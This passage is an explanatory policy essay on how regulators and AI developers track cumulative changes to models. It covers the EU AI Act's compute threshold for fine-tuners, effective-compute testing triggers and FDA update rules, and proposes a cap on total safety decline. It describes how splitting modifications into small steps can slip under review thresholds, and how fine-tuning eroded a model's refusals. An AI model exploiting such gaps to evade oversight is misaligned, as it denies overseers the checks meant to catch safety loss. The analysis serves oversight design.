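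Adding up changes to one system can also miss harm that appears in another. CERRE describes a hospital with four connected systems. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its provider retrains it on newer data, as planned, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But a second system uses the risk score to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery. Both may now receive scores unlike those they were tested on. The alarm system could get worse even though nobody has changed it and no provider has made a substantial modification.

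How regulators treat small changes matters even more for older systems. According to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules begin to apply are exempt until they undergo "significant design changes". Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If regulators judged each change separately, providers of other systems could rebuild them in small steps and keep the exemption.

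### A third of the original training

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, apply to a model's provider, usually the company that developed it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation.

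The guidelines, which are not legally binding, don't specify whether successive modifications count together. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes this gap and advises companies to track their modifications in case these are counted together.

An example shows how much depends on the answer. The Commission gives an approximate formula for the computation used to train many language models:

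C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose another company trains the model further four times, using 1.5 trillion tokens each time.

| Modification | Share of original computation | Running total | Share of all computation up to the previous version |
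|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 9.1% |
| Third | 10% | 30% | 8.3% |
| Fourth | 10% | 40% | 7.7% |

The company passes the one-third mark at the fourth modification if the modifications count together, but never passes it if they count separately. Comparing each modification with the previous version would make later ones look even smaller, because the total computation keeps growing.

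Even with a running total, the result could be uncertain. The Commission accepts estimates of computation with an error of up to 30%, so the true total here could be anywhere from 28% to 52%. And if four companies each made one of these modifications to the model they received from the last, none would have used more than a tenth of the original computation. Orrick adds that a company below the threshold has no duty under the Act to tell the original provider what it changed, so perhaps nobody would know the total.

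The Commission treats all of the original provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, however much computation that work uses. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must still assess that risk continuously, and the Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions. These checks could reveal a gradual decline, but the guidelines don't limit how much a model may decline in total.

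Adding up computation would not have caught the harm in the fine-tuning experiments. In the five-domain experiment by Guo and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat processed 75,000 examples, counting repeats. If an example averages 500 tokens, that is 37.5 million tokens, compared with about 2 trillion in the underlying model's training. The fine-tuning would then have used roughly 0.002% of the original computation, yet the model lost nearly three-quarters of its safety score. At that rate, a developer could fine-tune the model on nearly 90,000 domains before using a third of the original computation.

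The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities, and the threshold determines who has legal duties, not whether a model is safe. Using computation to track damage has the same flaw as counting a worker's movements without measuring their force.

### The developers' own triggers

Companies that build the most capable models also publish policies on when to test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Several early versions based this timing on "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained with twice the computation and an algorithm twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

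| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Time | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Every three months | |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold | | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements | |

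Anthropic's 2024 policy was to compare a model with the last one that had a full assessment, much as the FDA compares a device with the last cleared version. Three successive 60% increases in effective compute would therefore trigger an assessment, because together they multiply it by about 4.1. No single increase would trigger one if each model were compared only with the version just before it.

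The time trigger was cruder but covered more. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no precise measure of how much fine-tuning and similar work improved a model. Six months of small updates would lead to an assessment even if each one seemed trivial. OpenAI's April 2025 policy relied more on judgement. It covered new frontier models, but it covered incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. Companies revise these policies often, so these triggers may no longer be in force.

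All of these policies were designed mainly to detect gains in dangerous capabilities. The harm in the fine-tuning experiments was a loss of safe behaviour, which could be severe even when general knowledge barely changed, so a capability-based trigger would probably miss it. A time-based trigger would at least prompt another assessment, but testers would find the problem only if they also measured refusals and other safe behaviour.

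### The case against counting everything

Full reviews are expensive, and most updates are harmless. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third threshold on the grounds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. CERRE warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage providers from improving their systems. Its series of papers had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable, because a provider that delays an update to avoid a review may leave a known fault in place.

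FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project with the University of California, San Francisco, on approving frequent updates. The researchers note that using a new test set for every modification may also be impractical when most changes are minor or come in quick succession. They planned to develop a way to reuse one central set. This is difficult because developers who repeatedly choose updates by their results on the same questions can end up with a model that improves only on those questions.

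Security fixes are a stronger reason for exceptions, since attackers can exploit a flaw during a review. The FDA usually doesn't require a new 510(k) for a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, but the manufacturer must check that the change has no other effects. That condition is hard to meet with a language model, because training it to resist a new attack can also change how it answers harmless questions. Both behaviors depend on many of the same weights.

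Frequent reviews can also become routine. Suppose one update in 100 does serious harm, and a test detects 80% of harmful updates but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Over 100 updates, reviewers can expect about five false alarms and fewer than one correct alarm. After several false alarms in a row, they may approve the next flagged update without much thought. Developers might also respond to frequent reviews by combining many changes into a few large releases. That would reduce the number of reviews but make it harder to tell which change caused a problem, as with the GPT-4o update.

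### Periodic reviews and a limit on total decline

Most of these objections are to reviewing every update in full, which counting small changes together doesn't require. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic reassessment of whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification. A developer that released weekly updates and did a full review every quarter would carry out four reviews a year instead of 52. If each update lowered the model's safety score by half a point, the score would fall by at most 6.5 points between reviews.

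Under a fixed schedule, a much larger loss could occur just after a review and remain until the next. A developer could also set a limit on total decline, such as five points below a fixed baseline. Every update would get a short automated test, and a full review would follow when the decline reached that limit or the quarter ended, whichever came first. This treats a model's decline like a worker's daily dose, except that the total doesn't reset overnight.

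FDA lets manufacturers release a change that needs no clearance while another, independent change is under review. An AI developer could likewise release an urgent security fix immediately and include its effect in the next comparison with the baseline, so that the fix still counts toward the total change.

The developer should measure the total decline by comparing the latest version directly with the original, not by adding up the estimated losses from each update. Adding up ten 200-prompt comparisons, each with new prompts for both versions, raises the standard error from about 3 points to about 9.5, which is too large to enforce a five-point limit. Even a single comparison with the original is too imprecise for that limit with 200 prompts, so the short test would need more.

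Developers could come to treat an allowance as permission to lose five points. That may still be better than having no limit, because setting one requires someone to decide in advance how much loss is acceptable. But the limit only works if developers don't automatically lower the baseline at each review, which would renew the allowance.
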